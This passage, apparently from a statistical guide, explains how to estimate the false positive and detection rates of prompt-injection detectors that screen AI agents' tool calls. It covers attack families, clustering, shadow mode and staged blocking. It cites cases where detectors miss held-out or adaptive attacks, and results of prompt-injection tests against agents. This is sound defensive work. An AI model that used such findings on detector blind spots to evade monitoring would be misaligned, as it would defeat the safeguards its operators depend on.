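| 80% | 62 | 246 | 6,147 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 3,458 |

The 50% row is the worst case, and its last figure is close to the ten thousand malicious files that Berlin and Saxe recommended. Estimating D to within 5 or 10 points takes far fewer malicious examples than the number of benign examples needed to estimate the FPR, because the company can tolerate errors of that size in D but has to know the FPR to hundredths of a point.

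Only malicious examples count towards n. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of 2,000 texts, 300 of which are positive cases. If a classifier finds 88% of them, the Wilson interval runs from 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30 positive cases, it would run from 71.9% to 95.5%, however many negative texts were in the set.

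A buyer may only need to know that D is above some floor. The one-sided 95% lower bound for 40 of 50 is 68%, so the company can claim a floor of 65% but not one of 70%. If the true rate is 80%, a test needs 18 attacks to have an 80% chance of proving a floor of 50%, about 120 for a floor of 70%, and about 440 for 75%. Very high floors can be proved with few attacks only if the detector misses none. In that case, a floor of 90% takes 29 attacks, 95% takes 59, and 99% takes 299.

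### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

A detection rate means little without the FPR at which the testers measured it. Jacob and colleagues report four operating points for the detector they trained. The last column applies them to the company's traffic and costs:

| FPR | Attacks caught | Company's gain or loss a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | −$7,052 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | −$3,122 |
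| 0.1% | 65.3% | −$147 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | +$75 |

The setting that catches 94.8% of attacks is by far the worst for the company, even though it catches twice as many as the setting that catches 47.5%. If one vendor advertised 94.8% and a rival advertised 47.5%, both could be describing the same detector at different settings.

Summary scores such as the area under the curve (AUC) don't solve this. AUC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign case, and it averages detection rates over every FPR, including ones nobody would use. In the same evaluation, PromptGuard has an AUC of 0.874 and InjecGuard 0.765, but at an FPR of 1% InjecGuard catches 20.4% of attacks and PromptGuard 12.8%. At 0.1% PromptGuard leads by 9.4% to 6.6%, and at 0.05% InjecGuard leads again. Operators therefore need to compare detectors at the FPR they intend to use.

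In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated their own detector, adjusting its threshold to match each competitor's published FPR before comparing detection rates. This is fairer than comparing default settings, but if a competitor measured its FPR on easier benign examples, the two detectors' FPRs could still differ on the same examples.

Two detectors set to the same measured FPR can also have different true FPRs. Liu set thresholds for a 1% FPR using 585 benign AgentDojo outputs, so at most five could be flagged. Even if those outputs were independent, the true FPR at such a threshold could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2%. One of the test sets in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* has only 40 benign cases, so the measured FPR can be 0% or 2.5% but not 1%. The detection rates the paper reports at 1% FPR vary accordingly. For one of its strongest models, the average over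 three data splits is 74%, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

The error affects the detection rate wherever that rate changes quickly with the threshold. For Jacob and colleagues' detector, the detection rate differs by 18 points between an FPR of 0.05% and one of 0.1%, which is more than the sampling error from 50 attacks. The company's 80% is a fair estimate for the threshold it used, but a claim of "80% at an FPR of 0.1%" would also depend on how many benign examples were used to estimate the 0.1%.

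Once the thresholds are comparable, distinguishing a detector that catches 80% of attacks from one that catches 85% takes about 900 attacks per detector, at 95% confidence and with an 80% chance of finding the difference. Testing both detectors on the same attacks requires fewer, about 470 in total if they disagree on 15% of them.

### Attacks come in families

All of these sample sizes assume independent attacks. Suppose the company's 50 malicious calls are ten variants each of five attacks, and the detector catches every variant of four attacks and none of the fifth. It has caught 40 of 50 calls, but only the five attack families are independent, and it has caught four of those. The exact 95% interval for 4 of 5 is 28% to 99%, so p* could be anywhere from 0.035% to 0.124%. If live attackers favour the fifth family, the detector will miss most of their calls.

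Published test sets have this structure. The 584 injected outputs that Liu built for τ-bench come from 62 attack instructions, and one AgentDojo set of 432 comes from three templates. (When variants are only partly alike, the effective sample size lies between the number of families and the number of examples.)

An overall detection rate also depends on how many examples of each attack family the testers included. In Liu's breakdown of BIPIA, the detector Sheltron caught 88% of one group of attacks and 16% of another, a difference that an average would not show. Testers should report each family separately, though each then needs its own sample. If a detector catches all ten attacks tested from one family, that result supports a floor of only 74% on its detection rate for that family.

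To estimate how well a detector will perform on new families, researchers remove a whole family from training and test on it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with public datasets and classifiers trained on the internal activations of language models. One dataset contains attempts to extract a password. A classifier trained on some of its examples caught 99.5% of 27,728 others, with a sampling error below 0.1 points. When Fomin removed the whole dataset from training, the classifier caught 79.4% of a sample of about 10,000. Adding test examples from the same dataset would have made the 99.5% estimate more precise, but would not have revealed this drop.

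Across the six collections that contain only attacks, the detection rate for a held-out collection ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%. At the threshold used, the classifier also flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, so the detection rates would probably be lower at an FPR the company could accept.

It isn't obvious in advance what counts as a family. Two of Fomin's collections consist of harmful requests. Holding them out of training one at a time gave a combined detection rate of 71.1%, but holding out both together gave 44.6%, apparently because training on one helped the classifier detect the other. For three collections of injections hidden in documents and tool outputs, holding them out together instead of one at a time made almost no difference.

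Attack text that a detector never saw in training can still come from a family it was trained on. PIGuard's published training data includes most of the text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none from its test half. At an FPR of 1%, PIGuard still caught 95.1% of attacks in the test half. Liu attributes this to the two halves coming from the same generator and going into the same kinds of document. On AgentDojo, PIGuard caught 2.1% of attacks. The company's p* would be 0.119% with the BIPIA rate and 0.003% with the AgentDojo rate.

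In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set three detectors to an FPR of 1% on a benchmark of direct prompts, then ran them on other kinds of attack without changing the thresholds. They missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. His smallest group had 60 attacks, so sampling error would explain a difference of about 13 points at most. Shire and Kim, who kept related examples from appearing in both training and test data, found a similar drop in one of their own detectors. It caught nearly all attacks in most settings but only 43.5% of those in the computer code domain.

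*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) is a counterexample. It held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector caught at least 99.9% of every one with no false positives. All four families try to reveal an application's hidden instructions, so they may have more in common than Fomin's collections do. Even if the four were a random sample of such families, success on all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the detector handles at least 47% of such families. Showing that it handles at least 80% would take 14 families without a failure.

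### Synthetic and real attacks

Software can generate thousands of malicious examples in minutes by combining attack templates with benign documents. Jacob and colleagues built all the attacks in their evaluation set from published templates and frameworks, and used the attacks people devised for a hacking competition only in training. Their 94.8% result is therefore weak evidence about attacks written by determined people. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* uses no newly generated prompts, to reduce the risk of building the researchers' own assumptions about attacks into the test.

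Attacks written by people are also plentiful. *CourtGuard* (2025) draws its test attacks from LLMail-Inject, a set of more than 460,000 submitted by participants in an email-based challenge. These are more realistic than templates, but people in a challenge have different aims from criminals, and many entries are presumably repeated attempts at the same idea. Attacks and dangerous actions from actual use are much scarcer. Anthropic evaluated auto mode on 52 real cases, which is about all the company has.

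The evidence that synthetic attacks are easier to detect is mixed. When each dataset was held out of training, Fomin's classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which is synthetic, and 71.4% of those in LLMail-Inject. But its accuracy was only 63.1% on BIPIA, which is also synthetic and about 95% malicious. The InjecAgent result also depended on which language model supplied the activations, since a classifier built on a smaller model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

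It is safest to report results for synthetic and real attacks separately. If a detector catches 98% of 10,000 synthetic attacks and 30 of 50 real ones, the pooled rate is 97.8%, and the real attacks barely affect it. Synthetic attacks are useful for finding attack families that a detector misses and for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. The 50 real attacks are better evidence for estimating D in live use, even though their interval runs from about 45% to 74%.

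### When attackers adapt

A confidence interval describes the population from which the examples came. Ordinary users will go on making similar calls whether or not the company has a detector, so a sample of benign calls can represent future ones. Attackers, however, choose what to send and have a reason to avoid whatever the detector catches. There is no fixed population of future attacks to sample, so the interval of 66% to 90% describes attacks like those in the test, not future attacks in general.

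Researchers who measure detection rates mostly accept that an attacker who adapts to the detector can lower them. Liu calls his detection rates upper bounds because a determined attacker would lower all of them, but notes that his false positive results don't depend on the attacker. Shire and Kim assume an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector. Fomin warns that a classifier that does well on held-out datasets may still fail against attacks designed to evade it, and cites work in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defences.

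The company can't learn how far the detection rate will fall by collecting more examples of old attacks, but it can calculate how far the rate could fall before blocking costs more than it saves. At an FPR of 0.05%, wrongful blocks cost $400 a day, so the detector has to stop at least 40% of attacks. At 0.01%, it has to stop only 8%. A lower FPR therefore lets detection fall further as attackers improve, provided the stricter threshold doesn't reduce the initial detection rate too much. The company should also keep testing with new attacks and record the date of each measured detection rate.

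## When examples are repeated or unlike real traffic

A test of 2,995 benign calls with no false positives supports a 0.1% limit on the false positive rate only if each call is an independent draw from the traffic the detector will screen. Test examples often come in groups, such as calls from one session or prompts from one template, and their mix may differ from what users send. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't fix either problem.

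### Calls from the same session

Suppose the company extends its test to 10,000 benign calls by recording 200 sessions of 50 calls each. An agent that spends a whole session editing a security policy will make many similar calls, so if the detector flags one of them, it is more likely to flag others.

The correlation r between two calls in the same session measures this tendency. When flags are rare, r is close to the chance that the detector flags one call, given that it flagged another from the same session. The number of flags in a session of m calls then has a variance of

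m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1) × r],

because each call contributes p(1 − p) and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of calls adds r × p(1 − p). The part in square brackets, called the design effect, is the ratio of this variance to the variance for independent calls. Dividing by it gives the number of independent examples that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r].

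If r is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 10,000 calls therefore count as about 1,700, and an interval for the FPR is about 2.4 times as wide (the square root of 5.9). If the detector flags none of the calls, the upper bound depends heavily on r:

| Correlation r | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound after no flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 6,711 | 0.045% |
| 0.1 | 1,695 | 0.18% |
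| 0.5 | 392 | 0.76% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.49% |

The test would meet the company's limit of 0.1% only if r were below about 0.05.

These bounds are approximate because the formula matches the variance of the measured rate, not the exact chance that a test has no false positives. Suppose the detector flags 10% of calls in 1% of sessions and none in the rest. Its overall FPR is 0.1%, and r is about 0.1. The detector has a 14% chance of flagging none of the 10,000 calls, whereas the effective sample size implies 18%. If the calls were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

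Recording longer sessions hardly helps, because with 200 sessions and r at 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 2,000, however many calls each session contains. Anglin gives a similar example, with the same r, for a classifier that is right 90% of the time. Testing it on 400 texts gives an interval of ±4.3 points if each person wrote ten of them, and ±9.3 points if each wrote fifty.

The company can avoid the problem by drawing calls at random from all its traffic instead of recording whole sessions. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from a simulated population of 120,000, intervals that ignored the grouping were about as accurate as they should be.

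### Estimating the uncertainty from the groups

If the company has recorded whole sessions, it can estimate the uncertainty without knowing r. A cluster-robust standard error is calculated from the sum of the squared differences between each session's number of flags and the number expected at the overall rate. Correlation within sessions increases these differences, and therefore the standard error. The company can also use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole sessions at random with replacement and recalculates the FPR to see how much it varies.

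Ignoring the groups can make a confidence interval much too narrow. Anglin simulated datasets of 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a correlation of only about 0.11 between texts by the same person. Nominal 95% intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time.

Both methods wrongly show zero uncertainty when there are no flags, as do the normal and bootstrap intervals for independent calls. Anglin proposes adding an artificial person with one correct and one incorrect result before resampling. This worked well in simulations with a true rate of 90%, but it wouldn't help the company. Even with this addition, if there were no flags in 200 sessions of 50 calls, the cluster bootstrap's upper limit would be about 0.03%, the same as if all 10,000 calls were independent.

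Both methods are also unreliable with few groups, because a handful of sessions gives little information about how much sessions vary. With about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, Anglin's cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less than 90% of the time. A more cautious version, which also resamples the texts within each person, did better. Anglin's preferred formula further reduces the effective sample size to account for the number of groups. With five groups, this correction halves it.

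After a clean test, the company can instead treat each session as one example. None of the 200 sessions had a flag, so the upper bound on the share of sessions with any flag is 1.49%. If sessions are equally long, the FPR per call can't be higher than that share, so the 1.49% bound also applies to the FPR per call, whatever r is. This is no better than the bound from the original 200 calls.

The company could also estimate r by lowering the threshold until the detector flags a few dozen calls, then checking how many share a session. This assumes flags cluster to a similar degree at both thresholds.

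### Examples generated from a few originals

Generated test sets can be much more repetitive than recorded sessions. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier to sort messages from Rwandan patients by urgency. The specification required a million examples, and a program produced them in 130 seconds by combining a small stock of phrases with different openings, times, contexts and closing lines. In a later version, one phrase about a fever and a rash became 446 examples with the same label, which Bayizere counts as one observation.

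The 17,942 examples in the evaluation set were built from nine sentences, and half came from a single sentence. If examples from the same sentence always got the same result, the set would carry less information than four equally represented sentences. Bayizere's evaluation software counts distinct sentences and withheld all results for this set. Bayizere calculates that it takes at least 368 distinct sentences, with no errors on any of them, to show a rate below 1% for one dangerous error, labelling a critical case as routine.

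Bayizere didn't measure the correlation between examples from the same sentence, which was probably below 1. In a separate test, capitalising the text changed the classifier's answer for 31.5% of inputs, and a single typo changed it for 21%. Changes in the surrounding text could also matter. Bayizere accepts that generated examples carry more information when they differ in syntax or content, but says the amount has to be measured.

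Even a modest correlation between calls from the same template makes a generated set too weak for the company's needs. Suppose the company generates 3,000 benign calls from 30 templates and the detector flags none. If the correlation r is 0.1, the set is equivalent to about 275 independent calls, and the upper bound on the false positive rate is 1.1%.

Removing near-duplicates only partly helps. A phrase about a fever and a rash has one version in which patients describe themselves and another in which they describe a relative. The two versions share only 40% of their words, while the filter in *KinyaMed* flags only pairs that share at least 85%. People who write examples also repeat themselves. The cue list for three of the project's languages contained 100 accidental duplicates among 2,400 cues, and about 96% of the repeated cues led to identical sentences. Test builders should record the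 source of each example so they can group related ones later.

### Repeated attempts at the same scenario

Tests of AI agents often run each scenario many times. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports a test of prompt injection in a web browser, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. With the auto mode safeguards on, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.23% if all the attempts are independent, but 2.3% if only the scenarios are. This test measured attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to false positives on benign calls.

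The smaller bound applies to further attempts at the same 129 scenarios. For new scenarios, an operator should use 2.3%, unless there is evidence that attempts at one scenario vary a lot. The Trajectory Labs test also included ten attempts at each of its 72 scenarios, so no successes in 720 attempts would give bounds of 0.42% for the same scenarios and 4.1% for new ones.

Two other tests in the system card show how much the grouping of successes matters. Both gave an attacker 200 attempts per scenario against Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. In tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, 0.54% succeeded, but all 15 successes were in one of 14 scenarios.

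The second rate is much less certain than it looks. Its cluster-robust standard error is 3.9 times as large as one that treats the 2,800 attempts as independent, so they provide less information than 200 independent attempts would. Even this estimate is fragile, because without one particular scenario in the test, the measured rate and its standard error would both have been zero.

### Benign cases that look malicious

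Independent examples can still give a wrong estimate of a detector's false positive rate if they differ from live traffic, because the rate depends on which benign cases the detector is run on.

NotInject, a public test set, consists of benign prompts that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". To build it, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, and used a language model and three human reviewers to choose the most suspicious words. The same model wrote harmless sentences around those words, which people then checked. The result is 339 prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. Li and Liu ran several detectors on NotInject and on benign prompts from two other benchmarks:

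| Detector | Other benign prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu's own) | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% |

ProtectAI v2's FPR is three times as high on NotInject as on the other prompts, but two of the detectors have lower FPRs on NotInject. FPRs can differ even more between ordinary sets. Jacob and colleagues found that PromptGuard flagged 2.9% of their benign inputs, compared with 73.2% here, although the two teams may have used different settings.

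Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested newer filters on NotInject, which has 113 prompts each with one, two and three trigger words. Granite Guardian flagged 2 of the prompts with one trigger word, 6 with two and 12 with three. Their own filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339, which gives an upper bound of 0.88% on its false positive rate for prompts like these. All of these filters look mainly for harmful content, so a low rate here doesn't show that they can tell a prompt injection from a harmless prompt.

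Sets like NotInject may exaggerate the FPR because few users write sentences full of suspicious words, so the 43.4% for ProtectAI v2 shouldn't be compared with the company's limit of 0.1%. The result is still useful if the company knows how common such prompts are. If 0.23% of its benign calls resembled NotInject, a detector that wrongly flagged 43.4% of them would reach the 0.1% limit on those calls alone.

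Li and Liu also warn that NotInject may underestimate the problem in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. A set of difficult cases can show where a detector fails, but estimating its FPR in live use also requires knowing how often each kind of case occurs.

### Reweighting the mix

Berlin and Saxe propose dividing benign files into categories, such as business software and downloads from free software sites, and measuring the FPR in each. A buyer can then weight these rates by the mix on its own network:

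overall FPR = sum of (share of benign traffic × FPR) over all categories.

Suppose the company's benign calls fall into three categories, or strata, with the FPRs below. The same detector then has a different overall FPR on each mix of these categories.

| Kind of benign call | FPR | Company's traffic | Test set in equal parts | A security firm's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reads and searches | 0.02% | 95% | 33.3% | 80% |
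| Shell commands | 0.4% | 4% | 33.3% | 15% |
| Text about attacks | 5% | 1% | 33.3% | 5% |
| **Overall FPR** | | **0.085%** | **1.8%** | **0.33%** |

The detector meets the company's limit but would fail on the test set, and the security firm would have almost four times as many wrongful blocks per call as the company.

Reweighting corrects the mix of examples but doesn't add missing information. Suppose a test has 1,000 calls of each of three kinds, and the detector flags none of them. Routine calls make up 95% of the company's traffic but only 1,000 of the 3,000 test calls, so the upper bound on the weighted FPR is about 0.28%. If the test left out text about attacks, the FPR for that category could be anything up to 100%, which could add a percentage point to the overall rate, ten times the company's limit.

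A random sample of live traffic needs no reweighting, and 2,995 clean calls are enough for the overall limit. But it would contain only about 30 calls with text about attacks. If the company wants to measure the FPR more precisely, it should sample that category more heavily. The most efficient plan makes each stratum's sample proportional to its share of traffic multiplied by √(f(1 − f)), where f is its FPR. For 10,000 labelled calls, this gives:

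| Kind of benign call | Wrongful blocks a day | Random sample | Most efficient sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reads and searches | 19 | 9,500 | about 7,400 |
| Shell commands | 16 | 400 | about 1,400 |
| Text about attacks | 50 | 100 | about 1,200 |

The second sample measures the overall FPR as precisely as a random sample 2.6 times its size. It also estimates the FPR on text about attacks much more precisely. If the measured FPR on that text is 5%, the exact 95% interval is about 3.8% to 6.4% with 1,200 calls, but 1.6% to 11.3% with 100. The company doesn't know these FPRs in advance, so it would need a small pilot test to plan the sample.

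### People the average hides

In this example, calls containing text about attacks make up 1% of benign calls but 50 of the 85 wrongful blocks a day. An employee who writes about security could make 50 such calls in a session. If errors are independent, that employee would have a 92% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

The smaller the group, the higher its FPR can be without much effect on the overall FPR. If one customer makes 50 of the company's 100,000 daily calls and the detector blocks every one, the overall FPR rises by only 0.05 percentage points. A random sample of 2,995 calls has a 22% chance of containing none of that customer's calls. Even a correct upper bound on the overall FPR is therefore almost no help in estimating how often the detector blocks this customer's calls.

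Anglin recommends reporting results for relevant subgroups and planning the sample so that each subgroup is large enough. Collecting 2,995 clean calls for every language or customer is often impractical, so the company could keep the stricter limit for all traffic and set a looser limit of 1% for each group, which takes 299 clean calls. It should choose the groups before looking at the results.

Translating an English test set is a poor way to test a detector in another language. Bayizere first used phrases based on English medical concepts and machine translation. A Kinyarwanda speaker found the sentences grammatical but unlike anything a patient would say, partly because they kept English sentence structure and lacked the borrowed words people use in ordinary speech. A detector could have a low FPR on translations like these and still wrongly block real speakers.

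## Measuring on live traffic before blocking is switched on

Live traffic is the best source of realistic benign examples. In shadow mode, the detector classifies every call and the system records the result, but every call goes ahead. Anthropic ran its Constitutional Classifiers++, which screen conversations for dangerous content, in shadow mode. A company can use this mode to measure the FPR on the calls its agents make, then introduce blocking in stages.

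### Recording verdicts without acting on them

The company first freezes the detector and its threshold, because changing either would mean restarting the measurement. It then records each call with its score, verdict, user, session and tool. Reviewers examine the flagged calls, and the company calculates the 95% upper bound on the FPR. The company moves to the next stage if the bound is below the limit it set beforehand.

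Only the flagged calls need labels, because when about one call in 100,000 is an attack, the total number of calls is almost equal to the number of benign calls. At a dollar per label, labelling all 19,439 calls in the test planned earlier would cost $19,439. In shadow mode, the same number of calls would produce about 10 flags if the true FPR were 0.05% and about 19 if it were 0.1%, so the review would cost less than $20.

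The company could even skip the review. If F is the share of all calls that the detector flags, then F = (1 − b) × FPR + b × D, and so

FPR = (F − b × D) / (1 − b) ≤ F / (1 − b).

Counting every flag as a false positive therefore never understates the measured FPR. With one attack a day, it adds at most one flag a day, and the company can tolerate 100 a day. The company doesn't need to know b exactly, since dividing by 0.99 instead of 1 raises the result by only 1%. But if 1% of calls were attacks and the detector caught 80% of them, F would be 0.8% even with no false positives. Reviewers would then have to separate the attacks from the benign calls.

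Shadow mode is a poor way to measure the detection rate. A month of traffic contains about 30 attacks among 3 million calls, and any that the detector missed are among the calls nobody reviewed. The company still needs a separate set of malicious examples.

### Five hours or two weeks

The company's agents make 19,439 calls in under five hours, but these might come from only about 97 sessions of 200 calls each. If the correlation between calls in a session is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 930 independent calls, which is too few to support a 0.1% limit on the false positive rate even if the detector flags none of them. Two weeks of traffic, or 1.4 million calls, would be equivalent to about 67,000 independent calls.

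A longer run also covers more kinds of work. Suppose the company's payroll agent makes 20,000 calls on the last day of each month, and the detector flags 5% of them. If the FPR on everything else is 0.05%, the average for the month is 0.083%, which is within the limit, but blocking would stop 1,000 payroll calls in one day. A shadow run that ended before the last day of the month would not reveal this problem.

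The rule for zero counts applies to days as well as calls. If none of 14 days is like this, the 95% upper bound on the share of such days is still 19%, assuming days are independent. The company should therefore choose dates that include events it knows about, such as weekends, the end of a month and software releases.

Recurring false positives may show up quickly. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) tested a detector for programs that smuggle data out through domain name lookups. After the first two days of classifying traffic, the detector wrongly flagged at most one new domain a day. The paper suggests putting legitimate services on an allowlist before automatic blocking starts. Its count includes each domain only once, so without an allowlist the system could keep blocking the same services every day. After adding an allowlist, the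 company needs later traffic to measure the FPR of the changed system.

### What waiting costs

In shadow mode, the company suffers about $800 a day in harm that blocking would prevent, but it avoids the cost of wrongful blocks. If the FPR is 0.05%, the net cost of waiting is $400 a day, or $5,600 over two weeks. If the FPR is 0.5%, blocking immediately would lose a net $3,200 a day, or almost $45,000 over two weeks.

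The company can reduce the cost of waiting by asking users to approve flagged calls while it collects data. If, as assumed earlier, each answer costs $1 and users refuse half of the flagged attacks, asking gains about $350 a day at an FPR of 0.05%, only $50 less than blocking. If users refused only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's study, the gain would fall to about $59. A long trial is therefore cheap only if users read the prompts carefully.

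### When the labels are wrong

At an FPR of 0.1%, one labelling error per thousand calls is as large as the rate being measured. Suppose a test set of 10,000 calls labelled benign contains ten attacks. If the detector flags those ten attacks and ten benign calls, its measured FPR is 0.2%, about twice the true rate. If reviewers instead label the ten attacks correctly but mislabel the ten flagged benign calls as attacks, the measured FPR is zero.

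Hidden false positives are the greater danger in shadow mode, because reviewers may trust the detector when they see its flag. If they mislabel 30% of false positives as attacks, a detector with a true FPR of 0.1% would have about a 40% chance of passing the test of 19,439 calls, instead of 5%. The company can avoid this by counting every flag as a false positive unless separate evidence confirms an attack. Mixing in unflagged calls and hiding the detector's verdicts would also reduce the reviewers' bias.

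Labels often improve with time. Berlin and Saxe note that labels for new files are inevitably inaccurate at first, because the security vendors that testers rely on may not have caught up. They propose withholding updates from a malware detector for about 100 days, then testing it on files it hasn't seen. The company could keep its recorded verdicts and review the flags again a month later, when it may be clearer what each call did.

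### Looking more than once

A company that runs a detector in shadow mode for months can test it many times. If a detector with a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests on fresh traffic. The Bonferroni correction would require 99.5% confidence in each of ten planned tests.

Repeatedly checking the same growing set of results also raises the risk. Suppose the company recalculates the ordinary upper bound after every call and starts blocking the first time it falls below 0.1%. A detector with a true false positive rate of exactly 0.1% would have about a 17% chance of passing within 19,439 calls. *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (Pace and Salvan, 2020) shows that, in a simple model, ordinary confidence intervals recalculated as data accumulate will almost surely contradict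 each other at some point.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test for data that arrive one observation at a time. The company could use it to compare a good FPR of 0.05% with a bad one of 0.1%. The test tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the good rate divided by their probability under the bad rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each unflagged call multiplies it by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005, and each flag halves it.

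The company accepts the detector if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/5. If the true FPR is 0.1%, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. If the true FPR is 0.05%, the ratio has at most a 1 in 5 chance of ever falling to 1/5. These limits on the ratio give the following boundaries:

| Flags so far | Accept when total calls reach | Reject if the latest flag comes by call |
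|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,987 | not possible |
| 2 | 8,760 | not possible |
| 3 | 10,146 | 942 |
| 5 | 12,919 | 3,714 |
| 10 | 19,850 | 10,646 |

This test takes about 15,000 calls on average if the FPR is 0.05%, and fewer than 10,000 if it is 0.1%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average when the true FPR is either of those two values. The saving over a fixed test of 19,439 calls hardly matters to a company with 100,000 calls a day. Early rejection is more useful, since the test would usually reject a detector with an FPR of 1% within a few hundred calls, which takes about five minutes at that volume.

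A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, recalculated as data arrive, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, explain that an experimenter can therefore stop at any time and for any reason without losing the guarantee. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses such a sequence to declare a rate practically zero once the whole interval is below a chosen limit. The company could use the same rule to decide when to start blocking, with p* as the limit.

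Pace and Salvan describe a version due to the statistician Herbert Robbins. It keeps every rate whose likelihood is at least 5% of the average likelihood over all rates, weighted by a function chosen beforehand. If the company gives equal weight to all rates and sees no flags in n calls, it can exclude a rate p when

(n + 1) × (1 − p)^n < 0.05.

Ruling out a false positive rate of 0.1% takes about 12,400 clean calls, four times as many as a single planned test needs. The company can reduce this to about 4,700 by using a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999, which gives more weight to low rates. The 95% guarantee holds for any weights that are positive at every rate, so a bad choice of weights only makes the test longer, unlike a bad choice of prior in the expected-cost approach. Howard and colleagues report that their intervals can stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

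These boundaries still assume that calls are independent, so the earlier remedies for clustered flags apply here too.

### Enforcing in stages

Shadow mode can't show how people react to a block. Software companies face a similar problem when they release new versions, and many use canary tests, which *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes as experiments that randomly assign users to the current or new version and end as soon as the new one performs worse. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix used sequential tests to catch bugs and slowdowns in canary tests. Sequential tests allow continuous monitoring, so software can stop a bad release without a developer watching it.

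The company could write a plan like this before shadow mode begins:

| Stage | What happens to a flagged call | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | It goes ahead | Two weeks, including the end of a month, with an upper bound below 0.1% |
| Warning | The user has to approve it | One week, with no legitimate task repeatedly interrupted |
| Blocking in 1% of sessions | The system blocks it in those sessions | Two days, with retries and appeals working |
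| Blocking in 10% of sessions | The system blocks it in those sessions | One week, with the upper limit for the rise in failed sessions below five percentage points |
| Blocking in all sessions | The system blocks it | Blocking continues until it breaches a switch-off limit |

The 1% stage covers only about 1,000 calls a day, so it adds little evidence about the FPR, but it limits the damage from a mistake. If a software error raised the FPR to 1%, the company would wrongly block 10 calls a day instead of 1,000.

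The 10% stage is large enough to measure some of the harm. If the agents run 500 sessions a day, a week gives about 350 sessions with blocking and 3,150 without. If 5% of sessions normally fail and blocking raises this to 6%, the test would have about a 90% chance of showing that the rise is below five percentage points. The company should assign whole sessions at random, since choosing volunteers or a quiet department could make blocking look less disruptive than it is.

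### Blocks and late complaints

Once blocking starts, the company can no longer see what a flagged call would have done. It could let a random 10% of flagged calls through and examine the results. At an FPR of 0.05%, this would save $40 a day in wrongful blocks but allow $80 a day of harm from attacks, a net cost of $40 a day. The company shouldn't do this for payments or other calls that could cause serious damage.

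Complaints provide some of the missing information, but they can take months to arrive. In *Indicator of Benignity*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied false positives from the malicious-domain detectors of Palo Alto Networks, a security company. More than 65,000 organisations use its detections in their firewalls. From 2019 to 2024, users reported 123,491 suspected false positives, and the company accepted 98% of the reports.

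About 10% of the reports came within a week of detection, 23% within 30 days and half within 120 days. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a detector after more than four months of deployment. Part of the delay probably came before anyone tried to visit the domain, so users may notice a blocked tool call sooner. But if the company's users were as slow to complain, five justified complaints in the first week could mean about 50 eventually.

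Counting accepted reports overstates the number of false positives, because some of the domains were malicious when the detector flagged them. Many of the reported domains belonged to small businesses whose websites attackers had compromised, and the owners had removed the malicious code by the time someone complained.

Other false positives never lead to a complaint. Users may not notice a block, or may add the domain to their own allowlist without telling the vendor. Detectors of computer-generated domain names drew only 1,130 reports despite about 11 million detections a day, and Liu and colleagues consider them fairly accurate. However, almost none of these domains exist, so users would rarely notice a mistake.

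Liu and colleagues also built a program that searches the web for evidence that a flagged domain belongs to a legitimate organisation. They ran it in shadow mode for two months in 2025, so its results didn't change any verdicts by themselves. It got usable search results for only 16,033 of about 1.07 million domains, but the vendor's researchers confirmed 4,338 of those as false positives. Accepted user reports of false positives averaged about 3,400 every two months, so relying on user reports alone probably misses many of them.

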